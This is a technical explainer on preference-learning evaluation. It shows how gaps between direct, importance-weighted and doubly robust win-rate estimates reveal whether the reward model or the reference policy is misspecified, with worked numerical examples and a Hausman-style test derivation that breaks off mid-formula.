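# Diagnosing Which Part of a Preference Learning Pipeline Is Misspecified

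## Preference data, the fitted models and three estimates of a policy's win rate

In preference learning, people pick the one they like better of two outputs, and a statistical model learns to predict their choices. The best-known use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline in three steps: developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preference data to train a reward model, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

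In a preference learning pipeline, the fitted model of human preferences and the reference policy can each be wrong independently of the other. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses. The reference policy is the language model that wrote the responses people compared, or whatever is used in its place in the calculations. Developers can estimate how good a new model is from old human judgements instead of paying for new ones, but every way of doing so relies on at least one of these two components. If the estimate is off, they have to work out which one to fix.

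Statisticians call a model misspecified when no amount of data would make it match the truth. A trained reward model is fixed, so calling it misspecified just means that it differs from the truth.

### The data and the preference model

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses records that each contain four items: a prompt X, two responses Y1 and Y2, and a label Z. The reference policy, π_ref, generates the two responses independently. Z is 1 if a human preferred Y1 and 0 if the human preferred Y2.

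People disagree with each other and with themselves, so the learning target is a probability. Let g*(X, y, y′) be the true probability that people prefer response y to response y′ on prompt X, and let ĝ be a fitted version of it. Any function of this kind is a preference model. The definition doesn't require a response to have a quality that is independent of the response it is compared with.

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, adds exactly that. In Lambert's presentation each item has a positive latent strength, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

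P(y beats y′ on prompt X) = σ( r(X, y) − r(X, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A raw score such as 4.2 therefore can't be right or wrong by itself, and the scores can only be checked through the probabilities they imply.

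A reward model gives each response one score, r. Developers usually build it from a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score, and they train it by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs.

ĝ can differ from g* in two ways. The scores may be bad, or people's choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry form, in which case no scores can reproduce them. For example, if most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of a single number to each option fits all three preferences. Xu and colleagues list these as separate kinds of misspecification, but the estimates described below depend only on ĝ, so both kinds affect them only through ĝ.

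### What "reference policy" refers to

The phrase covers three roles, and it is easy to run them together.

The *author* is the policy that actually wrote the logged responses, and π_ref without a hat denotes it.

The *anchor* is the fixed model that training keeps the new policy close to. Training does this by penalizing the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. According to *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), the anchor is typically the supervised fine-tuned model, which developers train on example answers before using any preference data.

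The *denominator* is the reference policy's probability in the importance weight, w = π(y|X) / π_ref(y|X), where π is the target policy, the one being evaluated. A response that the target policy is three times as likely to write as the reference policy gets a weight of 3. Computing the weight requires a value for the reference probability, which comes from a model, π̂_ref. The resulting weight is ŵ.

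In the tidiest case one fine-tuned checkpoint fills all three roles. Often it doesn't, because nobody can say exactly who the author was. Xu and colleagues point out that the responses may come from a different language model than the one under training, or from a mixed set of models. Lambert's account of current practice fits this. Most of the popular datasets for training directly on preferences are now synthetic, with a frontier model judging the outputs of other models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two models from 2025, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. (In data like that the two responses don't even share an author, so the formulas below don't apply as they stand.)

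A pool of models can still count as one policy, the weighted average of its members, if the model that generates each response is drawn independently. Computing that average requires every member's probabilities, which a dataset of only text does not contain. Where no suitable model is available, Xu and colleagues get π̂_ref by fine-tuning a model on the logged responses.

Different checks concern different roles. Inspecting the importance weights checks whether the denominator, π̂_ref, matches the real author. Overlap, the extent to which the reference policy produces the responses that the target policy produces, concerns only the author, and improving π̂_ref will not create labels for responses that nobody logged. Collecting fresh responses from the target policy gives the data a new author and removes the need for a denominator. Checks on the reward model, such as comparing its predicted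 probabilities with observed choices or testing the Bradley–Terry form, do not directly concern any of the roles, although the author determined which responses the labels cover.

The remaining component, the anchor, is a choice rather than an estimate, and it can be a poor one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* describes a "training-inference metric mismatch" that arises because training scores a policy relative to its anchor, while inference uses only the policy's own probabilities. Comparing π̂_ref with whatever produced the data would not reveal this kind of problem.

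### Why the faulty part matters for training

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, maximises the average fitted reward r̂ minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref. It learns about human preferences only through r̂. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. Lambert's derivation starts from the same objective and shows that the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|X) · exp(r(X, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π(y|X) / π_ref(y|X)) plus a term that is the same for both responses and so cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the labels, but the reward now depends on the reference policy. Xu and colleagues bound how far each method can fall short of the best attainable expected reward when the Bradley–Terry form holds. The PPO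 bound includes the error in r̂ but not the error in π̂_ref, the estimated reference policy, and the reverse is true for DPO. A team that uses PPO and learns that its preference model is bad should therefore retrain the reward model or buy better labels, since improving π̂_ref would do little. A team that uses DPO has no separate reward model to retrain and should check π̂_ref instead. If the Bradley–Terry form itself is wrong, both methods are affected.

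These are upper bounds, so they show which errors can hurt but not how much they do in a given run. It is also ambiguous what counts as a wrong reference policy in DPO. The derivation holds for any fixed reference policy, including one that did not generate the data. Optimisation is still well defined in that case, but it pulls toward a different model from the one that generated the data. Xu and colleagues' bound for DPO measures the reference policy's error against the policy that generated the data.

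### The win rate and three ways to estimate it

The quantity to estimate is the probability that the target policy's response beats a response from the reference policy:

p*(π) = E[ g*(X, y, y′) ], with y from π and y′ from π_ref.

Xu and colleagues call a policy's win rate its "total preference". A policy compared with itself has a win rate of one half. Their paper gives three estimates of the win rate, each an average over the logged records.

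The **direct estimate** (DM, for "direct method") is the average of

½ [ ĝ(X, y, Y1) + ĝ(X, y, Y2) ], with y from π.

DM runs the target policy on the logged prompts, compares each new response with both logged responses, and uses the preference model to predict the winner. The human labels affect the estimate only if someone used them to fit ĝ. DM doesn't use π̂_ref because the opponents are the actual logged responses, so it needs their text but not the probabilities the author assigned to them.

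The **weighted estimate** (IS, for "importance sampling") is the average of

½ [ ŵ(Y1) · Z + ŵ(Y2) · (1 − Z) ].

Only one of the two terms is nonzero in each record, so each record contributes half the weight of the winning response. The estimate uses no new responses and no preference model. Wins by responses that the target policy is likely to produce count for more than wins by responses it would seldom produce.

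Reweighting works because the reference probabilities cancel. The reference policy produces response y with probability π_ref(y|X), and multiplying this by the weight π(y|X) / π_ref(y|X) leaves π(y|X), the probability that the target policy produces y. If the denominator is wrong, the reference probabilities don't cancel. Reweighting also requires coverage, so Xu and colleagues assume that the ratios π(y|X) / π_ref(y|X) and π(y|X) / π̂_ref(y|X) stay below a fixed bound. If the target policy produces a response that the reference policy never does, there are no logged wins or losses for that response to reweight.

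The **doubly robust estimate** (DR) is the average of

½ [ ĝ(X, y, Y1) + ĝ(X, y, Y2) ] + ½ [ ŵ(Y1) − ŵ(Y2) ] · [ Z − ĝ(X, Y1, Y2) ].

The first half is the DM estimate. The second half is a correction, whose last factor is the preference model's error on a pair that a human has judged. If ĝ predicted 0.7 and the human preferred Y1, the error is 0.3. These errors are measured on the reference policy's responses, and the weights adjust them to reflect the target policy's responses. A pair whose two responses have equal weights contributes nothing to the correction.

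*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains an estimator of this form in two ways. The first starts with the model's predictions, uses weighting to estimate their bias, and subtracts it. The second starts with weighting but applies it to the model's errors instead of the raw outcomes, since errors usually vary less. Both give the same formula.

The compact formula for DR requires ĝ to be consistent under a swap: if it gives y a 60% chance of beating y′, it must give y′ a 40% chance of beating y. Any Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition. A language model judge that favours whichever response comes first does not, and the correction will then be wrong even if the weights are perfect. Averaging the judge's predictions over both orders fixes this.

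### Where the estimates come from

These ideas predate language models. *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models* (Bang and Robins, 2005) considers a study in which some subjects' outcomes are missing. The analyst can fit a regression that predicts outcomes from the subjects' characteristics, then average its predictions over all subjects. Or the analyst can model each subject's chance of being observed and divide each observed outcome by that chance, so that an observed subject of a kind that usually goes missing counts for several. The second method dates to Horvitz and Thompson (1952). Statisticians long debated which method to prefer, since each fails when its own model is wrong. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao proposed an estimator that combines the two in 1994, and Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins showed in 1999 that it still works when only one of the two models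 is correct.

In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) applied the combination to off-policy evaluation, which means judging a new policy from data that an old one collected. Their examples include a website that learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed but learns nothing about the ones it didn't show. They note that the direct method can have a large bias, because analysts typically fit the reward model without knowing the new policy, and the model may be accurate mostly in regions that the new policy rarely visits. Weighting is less prone to bias but has a large variance, especially when the two policies differ a lot.

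Dudík and colleagues thought the past policy was usually the easier thing to model, because a website's operators know their own rules for choosing advertisements well, and sometimes perfectly. This reason doesn't apply to preference data when it is unclear who or what wrote the responses.

Work on off-policy evaluation from human preferences is recent. *Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks* (2023) gave, as far as its authors knew, the first theoretical guarantee for it. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) considered responses that one model generates and humans re-rank, and proposed both a reward-model estimate and a weighted estimate for evaluating another model without a new human study. Xu and colleagues supplied the doubly robust combination for pairs. Unlike in earlier versions, each label applies to two responses,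 so the estimator uses each record twice, once as a win or loss for Y1 and once as the opposite result for Y2.

### Double robustness

An estimate is doubly robust if it converges to the truth, as data accumulate, whenever at least one of its two models is right, even if the analyst doesn't know which. Bang and Robins describe this as giving the analyst "two chances, instead of only one". For the win rate, the two models are ĝ and π̂_ref, and the property holds under the coverage assumption. Xu and colleagues also assume that both models are fitted to data separate from the records being averaged, which an analyst can arrange by splitting the dataset.

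The algebra behind the property is short. With a swap-consistent ĝ, the average error of DR works out to

½ E{ [ (ŵ(Y1) − w(Y1)) − (ŵ(Y2) − w(Y2)) ] · [ g*(X, Y1, Y2) − ĝ(X, Y1, Y2) ] }.

It is a product of the error in the weights and the error in the preference model, so it is zero if either error is zero everywhere.

A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible answers, one short and one long. The reference policy writes the short answer 80% of the time, and the target policy writes it 40% of the time. People prefer the long answer to the short one in 70% of comparisons, and are indifferent between two copies of the same answer. The true win rate is then 0.58. Now break each component in turn. The bad preference model overrates length and predicts that the long answer wins 90% of the time. The bad π̂_ref treats the two answers as equally common in the log,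 which gives weights of 0.8 and 1.2 where the right ones are 0.5 and 3. With unlimited data the estimates settle at these values:

| Estimate | Both right | Only ĝ wrong | Only π̂_ref wrong | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DM | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| IS | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| DR | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Errors in π̂_ref don't affect DM, and errors in ĝ don't affect IS. DR remains accurate when only one of the two models is wrong. When both are wrong, DR loses this guarantee, and here its error is almost as large as DM's.

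The property can also hold in finite samples. Bang and Robins simulated a missing-data problem 1,000 times, with 500 subjects each time and a true mean of 1. The regression estimate had a bias of −0.36 when the outcome model was false, and the weighted estimate had a bias of −0.31 when the model of who goes missing was false. The doubly robust estimate had a bias of −0.02 with only the outcome model false, 0.00 with only the missingness model false, and −0.32 with both false. Bang and Robins also noted that comparing the three estimates can serve as a test of each model.

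## The case that gaps between the estimates identify the wrong model

Bang and Robins remark that comparing the three estimates can test each model. The argument is that if the preference model is right, DM and DR both converge to the true win rate, so a difference between them that persists as data accumulate is evidence against the preference model. If the reference policy is right, IS and DR both converge to the true win rate, so a persistent difference between those two is evidence against the reference policy. An analyst who already has the three estimates can therefore test both models by comparing DR with each of the other two.

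The algebra shows which data each subtraction uses, and it reveals a condition on the preference model that is easy to miss in the verbal argument. The derivation only applies algebra to published estimators. Xu and colleagues use the formulas for estimation and training, not to find faults. Below, ŵ1 and ŵ2 are the estimated weights of the two logged responses, and ĝ12 is ĝ(X, Y1, Y2), the fitted probability that people prefer Y1 to Y2.

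### The reward-side gap

DR is DM plus a correction, so subtracting DM leaves the correction alone:

DR − DM = average of ½ (ŵ1 − ŵ2)(Z − ĝ12).

Take one record and imagine showing the same two responses to many people. The label Z varies from person to person, and its average is the true probability g*(X, Y1, Y2), or g*12 for short. The weights stay the same, because they depend only on the prompt and the responses. The expected contribution of this record is therefore

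½ (ŵ1 − ŵ2)(g*12 − ĝ12).

If the preference model is right, the second factor is zero for every record, so the expected gap is zero whatever the weights are. Even if the weights came from a language model that had nothing to do with the data, the errors they multiply would still average out to zero.

The formula no longer includes the target policy's new responses, since they appear only in DM. An analyst can therefore compute the reward-side gap from the logged pairs, their labels, the preference model's predictions and the weights, without generating any text.

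When the weights are right, the size of the gap is also useful because it estimates the preference model's bias. DR then has the true win rate as its mean, so the expected gap is the truth minus the expected value of DM, which is DM's bias with the sign reversed. A gap of −0.06 means that the preference model makes the target policy look six percentage points better than it is. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020), a paper on evaluating policies from logged data, says that the extent of a reward model's misspecification "cannot be easily quantified from data". The gap partly solves this problem. If the reference policy is known, the gap measures how much ĝ's errors distort this particular win rate, though not how wrong ĝ is in general.

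The argument assumes ĝ was fixed before the analyst looked at the labels. If developers fitted ĝ to the same records, the fitting may already have pushed the errors toward zero. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, give an extreme case from missing-data problems. When the regression is fitted by ordinary least squares and the weights are linear in the same variables, the weighted errors sum to exactly zero, so the regression and doubly robust estimates are equal whether or not the regression is right.

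### The policy-side gap

The labels appear in both DR and IS, and it isn't obvious that they cancel. Expanding the two formulas shows that they do. Each record contributes to IS

½ [ŵ1 Z + ŵ2 (1 − Z)] = ½ ŵ2 + ½ (ŵ1 − ŵ2) Z,

and it contributes to the correction in DR

½ (ŵ1 − ŵ2) Z − ½ (ŵ1 − ŵ2) ĝ12.

The term with Z is the same in both lines, so it disappears on subtraction. What remains of these two lines is −½ ŵ2 − ½ (ŵ1 − ŵ2) ĝ12. Collecting terms and putting DM back gives

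DR − IS = DM − average of ½ [ŵ1 ĝ12 + ŵ2 (1 − ĝ12)].

The second part is the IS formula with the preference model's prediction in place of the human label. The policy-side gap therefore compares two ways of computing the win rate that ĝ predicts for the target policy. DM scores responses sampled from the target policy, while the second part scores logged responses and reweights them to represent the target policy's. The two results agree if the reweighting works.

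To see this, suppose π̂_ref = π_ref, so that the weights are the true ones, w1 and w2. Multiplying by w1 turns an average over the reference policy's Y1 into an average over responses y from the target policy:

E[½ w1 ĝ(X, Y1, Y2)] = ½ E[ĝ(X, y, Y2)].

The other term needs one extra step. If ĝ satisfies ĝ(x, y, y′) = 1 − ĝ(x, y′, y), then 1 − ĝ(X, Y1, Y2) equals ĝ(X, Y2, Y1), and so

E[½ w2 (1 − ĝ(X, Y1, Y2))] = ½ E[w2 ĝ(X, Y2, Y1)] = ½ E[ĝ(X, y, Y1)].

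The two results add up to the expected value of DM, and the expected gap is zero. The derivation doesn't use the true preferences g*, so it holds however wrong ĝ is about what people prefer. But the reweighting step needs coverage, and without it a gap may appear even if π̂_ref is exactly right.

Because the labels cancel, careless or unusual annotators can't produce a policy-side gap. The right-hand side of the formula also needs no labels, so a team with 5,000 labelled pairs and 100,000 unlabelled pairs from the same source can compute it on all of them, which estimates the same quantity with much less noise. This gap still requires new responses from the target policy, because DM is part of it.

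The argument is not specific to preference models, because with the right weights, reweighted logs should reproduce the target policy's average of any function of the responses. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) states this as a general identity that importance weights should satisfy over a whole class of test functions. The policy-side gap applies the identity to one function, ĝ, so what it can detect depends on ĝ. If ĝ assigns every pair a 50% preference probability, the gap reduces to ½ minus a quarter of the average of ŵ1 + ŵ2, which only checks whether the weights average to one. A preference model that distinguishes strongly between responses gives a more demanding check, even if its preferences differ from human ones.

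### Why comparing DM with IS is not enough

It is tempting to skip DR and compare the two simpler estimates. Subtracting one gap from the other shows what that comparison contains:

DM − IS = (DR − IS) − (DR − DM).

The difference between the DM and IS estimates is the policy-side gap minus the reward-side gap. A nonzero difference shows that something is wrong, but it can come from a bad preference model, a bad reference policy or both. The two errors can also cancel, so that DM and IS agree but are both wrong. This is worse than a disagreement because it looks like confirmation.

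DR separates the faults because it shares one component with each of the other estimates and tolerates an error in the component it doesn't share. This gives four cases:

| What is wrong | Reward-side gap (DR − DM) | Policy-side gap (DR − IS) | DM − IS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Only the preference model | Usually not zero | Zero | Usually not zero |
| Only the reference policy | Zero | Usually not zero | Usually not zero |
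| Both | Usually not zero | Usually not zero | Anything, including zero |

The entries are long-run averages. No gap is exactly zero in a real dataset, so the analyst needs a standard error to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. The zeros in the middle two rows are guaranteed, given coverage and a swap-consistent ĝ. The entries marked "usually not zero" are not guaranteed, because errors in different places can cancel out. A clear gap is therefore stronger evidence that there is a fault than a zero gap is that there is none.

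### A worked example

Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy writes A 50% of the time, and the target policy writes A 80% of the time. People prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons and split evenly between two copies of the same response.

A beats a random response from the reference policy with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6, and B does so with probability 0.4. The target policy's true win rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

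If no model is wrong, DM uses the true probabilities and gives 0.56. For IS, the correct weights are 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for B. The winning response in a logged pair is A 60% of the time and B 40%, and each record contributes half the winner's weight, so IS is ½ × (0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.56. The correction in DR averages zero, so DR is also 0.56.

**Only the preference model is wrong.** Suppose ĝ(A, B) is 0.9 instead of 0.7. The model then predicts that A beats a random reference response with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, so DM becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. IS is still 0.56 because it doesn't use ĝ. Pairs of identical responses add nothing to the correction in DR because their weights are equal. The other half of the records pair A with B. Half the difference in their weights is ½ × (1.6 − 0.4) = 0.6, and the model overrates A by 0.2, so each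 of these records contributes −0.12 on average. Over all records the correction is −0.06, and DR is 0.62 − 0.06 = 0.56.

**Only the reference policy is wrong.** Here ĝ is correct again, but π̂_ref(A) is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The weights become 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 for A and 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.333 for B. IS rises to ½ × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.333) = 0.667, while DM is 0.56. The correction averages zero because ĝ has no errors for the wrong weights to multiply, so DR is also 0.56.

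When both models are wrong, DM is still 0.62 and IS is still 0.667. Half the difference in weights is now ½ × (2 − 0.333) = 0.833. Multiplying by −0.2 gives −0.167 for a mixed pair, which averages to −0.083 over all records. DR is therefore 0.62 − 0.083 = 0.537.

| What is wrong | DM | IS | DR | DR − DM | DR − IS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the preference model | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.06 | 0 |
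| Only the reference policy | 0.56 | 0.667 | 0.56 | 0 | −0.107 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.667 | 0.537 | −0.083 | −0.130 |

The gaps have the predicted pattern. In the middle two rows, they also give the exact corrections needed, −0.06 for DM and −0.107 for IS. Their sizes are not meaningful in the last row, where DM is still only 0.06 too high but the reward-side gap is −0.083 because the bad weights magnify the preference model's error. When both gaps are clearly nonzero, an analyst can conclude that both components have problems but shouldn't use the gaps to decide which is worse.

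A small change to the last case makes DM and IS agree. If ĝ(A, B) stays at 0.9 but π̂_ref(A) is set to about 0.437, IS falls to 0.62, the same as DM. Anyone who compared only those two estimates would be reassured, even though the true win rate is 0.56. DR is about 0.546, so DR − DM and DR − IS are both about −0.074.

### Preference models that depend on order

The policy-side derivation used the swap condition, ĝ(x, y, y′) = 1 − ĝ(x, y′, y), also called antisymmetry because swapping the responses flips the sign of ĝ − ½. Xu and colleagues allow ĝ to be any external preference model, so the condition may not hold.

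To see how position bias affects the gaps, suppose both policies' probabilities in the example are exactly right, and the preference model's only error is adding 0.1 to the true probability for whichever response comes first. It then gives A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first, and B a probability of 0.4 when B comes first. If the two responses are identical, it gives the first one 0.6.

DM always puts the target policy's response first, so the target policy gets the whole bonus and DM is 0.66. The correction can't remove the bonus. When A comes first, the model overrates A by 0.1, and the record contributes 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.06. When B comes first, the model overrates B by 0.1, but the difference in weights changes sign, so the record contributes +0.06. The two orders are equally common, so the contributions cancel and DR is also 0.66, while IS is 0.56.

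The reward-side gap is zero and the policy-side gap is 0.10. According to the table, this pattern means that the reference policy is wrong and the preference model is right, but the reverse is true. The same cancellation happens when the size of the position bias varies from pair to pair. Any part of ĝ that stays the same when the responses swap places is multiplied by ŵ1 − ŵ2, which changes sign, so that part averages to zero in the correction.

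Averaging over both orders, or symmetrising the model, repairs the diagnosis too. The symmetrised prediction is

½ [ĝ(x, y, y′) + 1 − ĝ(x, y′, y)].

This gives ½ × (0.8 + 1 − 0.4) = 0.7 for A against B, which is the true value, and 0.5 for identical responses. All three estimates return to 0.56, so both gaps disappear. Symmetrising removes only the position bias. If the model also overrates long answers, that error remains and can show up in the reward-side gap, which is the gap that should reveal it.

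Another option is to leave the model alone and use a longer correction, which compares each outcome with the prediction made in the matching order:

½ ŵ1 [Z − ĝ(X, Y1, Y2)] + ½ ŵ2 [(1 − Z) − ĝ(X, Y2, Y1)].

The longer correction equals the compact one when ĝ is antisymmetric. For any other ĝ, it keeps DR correct whenever the weights are correct. In the example, the longer correction is −0.10, so DR is 0.56, the reward-side gap is −0.10 and the policy-side gap is zero, which is now the correct diagnosis. A team that wants to know whether its judge has a position bias might therefore prefer the longer correction, while a team that only wants the best estimate can symmetrise.

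Xu and colleagues remark that DR becomes IS when ĝ is set to zero. This is exact for the longer formula, but under the compact one DR and IS differ by half the weight of the second response, because a model that outputs zero in both orders isn't antisymmetric.

### Precedents for the method

The closest published precedent comes from medical statistics. Robins and colleagues consider an analyst who has fitted several models of who goes missing from a study and several models of the outcome, but can't be sure that any of them is right. They suggest computing a doubly robust estimate for every pairing and arranging the results in a grid. If a particular missingness model is right, all the estimates that use it should agree in large samples, whichever outcome model they use, so checking for that agreement tests the missingness model. An outcome model can be tested the same way, by comparing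 the estimates that share it.

In preference learning, π̂_ref takes the place of the missingness model and ĝ that of the outcome model. The two gaps are then the smallest version of the grid. Dudík and colleagues point out that DR contains both simpler estimates as special cases: it becomes the direct estimate if the past policy's estimated probabilities are infinite, so that every weight is zero, and it becomes the weighted estimate if the reward predictions are all zero. DR and DM therefore use the same preference model with two different sets of weights, one of them empty. DR and IS use the same weights with two different preference models, one of them empty. (For pairs, this needs the longer correction.)

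The comparison also works without empty models. A team with two preference models can compute DR with each, using the same weights both times. If the weights are right, the difference between the two results has a mean of zero even if both preference models are wrong, so a persistent difference is evidence against the reference policy. Teams often have suitable models available. Xu and colleagues, for example, used two in their training experiments, a Bradley–Terry model and a more general preference model that doesn't assume that form. With two candidate reference policies, such as the original fine-tuned checkpoint and a model fitted to the logged responses, a team can test the preference model in the same way.

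Robins and colleagues describe the agreement test as a check of fit that is "directly relevant" to the model's use in the final estimate. This relevance is perhaps the best argument for using gaps rather than general checks of model quality. A reward model can have many errors that don't affect the win rate of the policy being evaluated, and a general check will count them all. With the right weights, the reward-side gap reflects only the errors that change the win rate. But Robins and colleagues were outlining an approach they were still studying, and they warned that choosing the model that passes by the widest margin could easily select a wrong model that the test had little power to reject.

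No published work appears to use the two gaps together as a diagnostic, either in preference learning or in off-policy evaluation more broadly. Researchers often compute several of the estimates side by side, but usually to find the most accurate one. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* does this for psychological research, comparing four doubly robust methods with regression and weighting under various kinds of misspecification. In *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy*, Lee and Paik (2024) study the case where the policy that produced the data is unknown. They address the risk of misspecification with a more efficient doubly robust estimator, not a test of which model failed.

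Landesberg and Narayan's method is the closest to the reward-side gap, but it uses individual scores instead of pairs. They calibrate a language model judge's scores against a small set of trusted labels, then check for each new policy whether the average difference between the trusted label and the calibrated score is zero. In their benchmark of 4,961 prompts, where GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, the calibration passed this check for a near-copy of the original policy but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose trusted labels averaged 0.31 lower than the calibrated scores. They collect labels on the new policy's own responses, so they don't need to reweight errors measured on the old policy's responses.

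The case for using the two gaps as a diagnostic is therefore mathematical, and nobody seems to have reported how often they identify the right component in a pipeline with a known fault. An experiment by Xu and colleagues would be well suited to measuring this. They fine-tuned an EleutherAI model on film reviews and used it as the reference policy. A sentiment classifier labelled its outputs, and the target policy, trained on those labels with DPO, had a true win rate of 0.681. They then broke the preference model by replacing its output with random numbers between 0 and 1, broke the reference policy by substituting the model without fine-tuning, and measured the error of DR in all four combinations of intact and broken components.

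The algebra predicts the gaps there. Random predictions average 0.5, so if only the preference model is broken, DM should settle near 0.5 while IS and DR settle near 0.681. This would produce a reward-side gap of about 0.18 and no policy-side gap. If only the reference policy is broken, the reward-side gap should vanish, but the algebra doesn't determine the size of the policy-side gap. Breaking both would be the hardest test, because when the preference model outputs random numbers, the policy-side gap can show only that the weights don't average to one.

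## Turning a gap into a Hausman-style test

In a finite sample, a reward-side gap of −0.03 could come from a serious fault in the preference model or from chance. To judge which is more likely, an analyst divides the gap by its standard error. The hardest parts are getting that standard error right and being clear about which hypothesis is being tested.

### Hausman's test

*Specification Tests in Econometrics* (Hausman, 1978) describes a standard test for comparisons of this kind. The test compares two estimates of the same quantity. The first is efficient if the model's assumptions hold, meaning that no other well-behaved estimate has a smaller variance in large samples, but it is biased if they fail. The second is less precise but converges to the true value in either case. The two estimates should differ only by noise if the assumptions hold, and by more than that if they fail.

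Let q be the difference between the two estimates and V(q) its variance. For a single quantity the test statistic is

m = q² / V(q).

If the assumptions hold, m follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. For several quantities, q is a vector, V(q) is a matrix, and the statistic is q′V(q)⁻¹q, with one degree of freedom for each quantity.

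Both estimates use the same data, so V(q) would normally depend on the covariance between them. Hausman found a way around this:

V(q) = V(less precise estimate) − V(efficient estimate).

An earlier draft, Hausman (1976), proves by contradiction that the efficient estimate is uncorrelated with q, the less precise estimate minus the efficient one. If they were correlated, subtracting the right small multiple of q from the efficient estimate would reduce its variance. It would add no bias, because q averages zero when the assumptions hold. But no unbiased estimate has a smaller variance than an efficient one, so the correlation must be zero. The variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so the variance of the less precise estimate is the variance of the efficient one plus the variance of q. If the two standard errors are 0.05 and 0.04, the standard error of q is √(0.0025 − 0.0016) = 0.03.

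The two gaps fit this design, except that Hausman's second estimate converges to the truth whether or not the assumptions hold, while DR does so only if the component not being tested is right. This difference affects what the analyst can conclude from the size of a gap, but not the rate of false alarms, which depends only on what happens when the component being tested is right.

### Why the variance formula fails here

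Hausman's formula requires an efficient estimate, and DM, IS and DR may all be inefficient. Xu and colleagues prove that DR reaches the smallest possible variance if the errors in ĝ and π̂_ref both shrink to zero and their product shrinks fast enough. An analyst who knew these conditions held would not need a test. The policy-side test is also meant to work when ĝ is badly wrong, in which case DR can be very imprecise.

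The example with two responses shows how far off the formula can be. The reference policy writes A half the time, the target policy writes A 80% of the time, and people prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons. Let π̂_ref be exactly right, so that the policy-side test ought to pass, and change only the preference model. With enough new responses to make the sampling noise in DM negligible, the variances per pair are:

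| ĝ(A, B) | V(IS) | V(DR) | V(IS) − V(DR) | True variance of DR − IS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 (right) | 0.0864 | 0.0428 | 0.0436 | 0.0836 |
| 0.9 | 0.0864 | 0.0614 | 0.0250 | 0.1394 |
| 0.1 | 0.0864 | 0.0902 | −0.0038 | 0.0194 |

In the second row, a 5%-level test that uses the subtraction would reject the correct reference policy about 41% of the time. In the third row, the formula gives a negative variance, and more data would not help because these are the exact long-run values.

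In the first row, both models are right, yet the subtraction gives about half the true variance, and the test would reject about 16% of the time. This happens because DR isn't the most precise estimate available to someone who knows the reference policy. That person could get a more precise one by averaging ĝ over every opponent the reference policy might have written, instead of only the two in each record.

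On the reward side, subtracting the variances is valid in large samples if ĝ is fixed and correct, because the correction then averages zero for any given pair of responses and is therefore uncorrelated with DM. In a small sample, the estimate of the larger variance can still come out smaller than the other.

Econometricians run into the same trouble with ordinary regressions. *hausman*, the manual entry for the test in the statistics package Stata, includes a health insurance example in which the statistic is −0.18, although a chi-squared variable can't be negative. The dataset had only 45 uninsured people, and such failures happen "fairly often" according to the manual. The command also won't run on clustered data or data with sampling weights unless the user forces it. Arellano (1993) describes a related problem in data that follow the same people over time. If the amount of noise varies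 between observations or the noise persists over time, neither of the two usual estimators is reliably more efficient, so the subtraction isn't justified.

### A standard error from the pairs themselves

The general formula for the variance of a difference works for any two estimates:

V(a − b) = V(a) + V(b) − 2 Cov(a, b).

Stata's *suest* command, which also estimates the covariance, applies this formula to the insurance example and gets a statistic of 1.49 with three degrees of freedom, which is not statistically significant. Adkins, Campbell and colleagues (2012), in *The Hausman Test, and Some Alternatives, with Heteroskedastic Data*, ran simulations in which least squares was inefficient and concluded that a test based on directly estimating the variance of the difference "has good properties". Woutersen and Hausman (2018), in *Increasing the Power of Specification Tests*, likewise don't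 require either estimate to be efficient, only that each is approximately an average of one term per observation.

The estimates of the win rate meet this condition exactly, since each is an average over the same records. The analyst can therefore do the subtraction inside each record. For the reward-side gap, record i contributes

d_i = ½ (ŵ1 − ŵ2)(Z − ĝ12),

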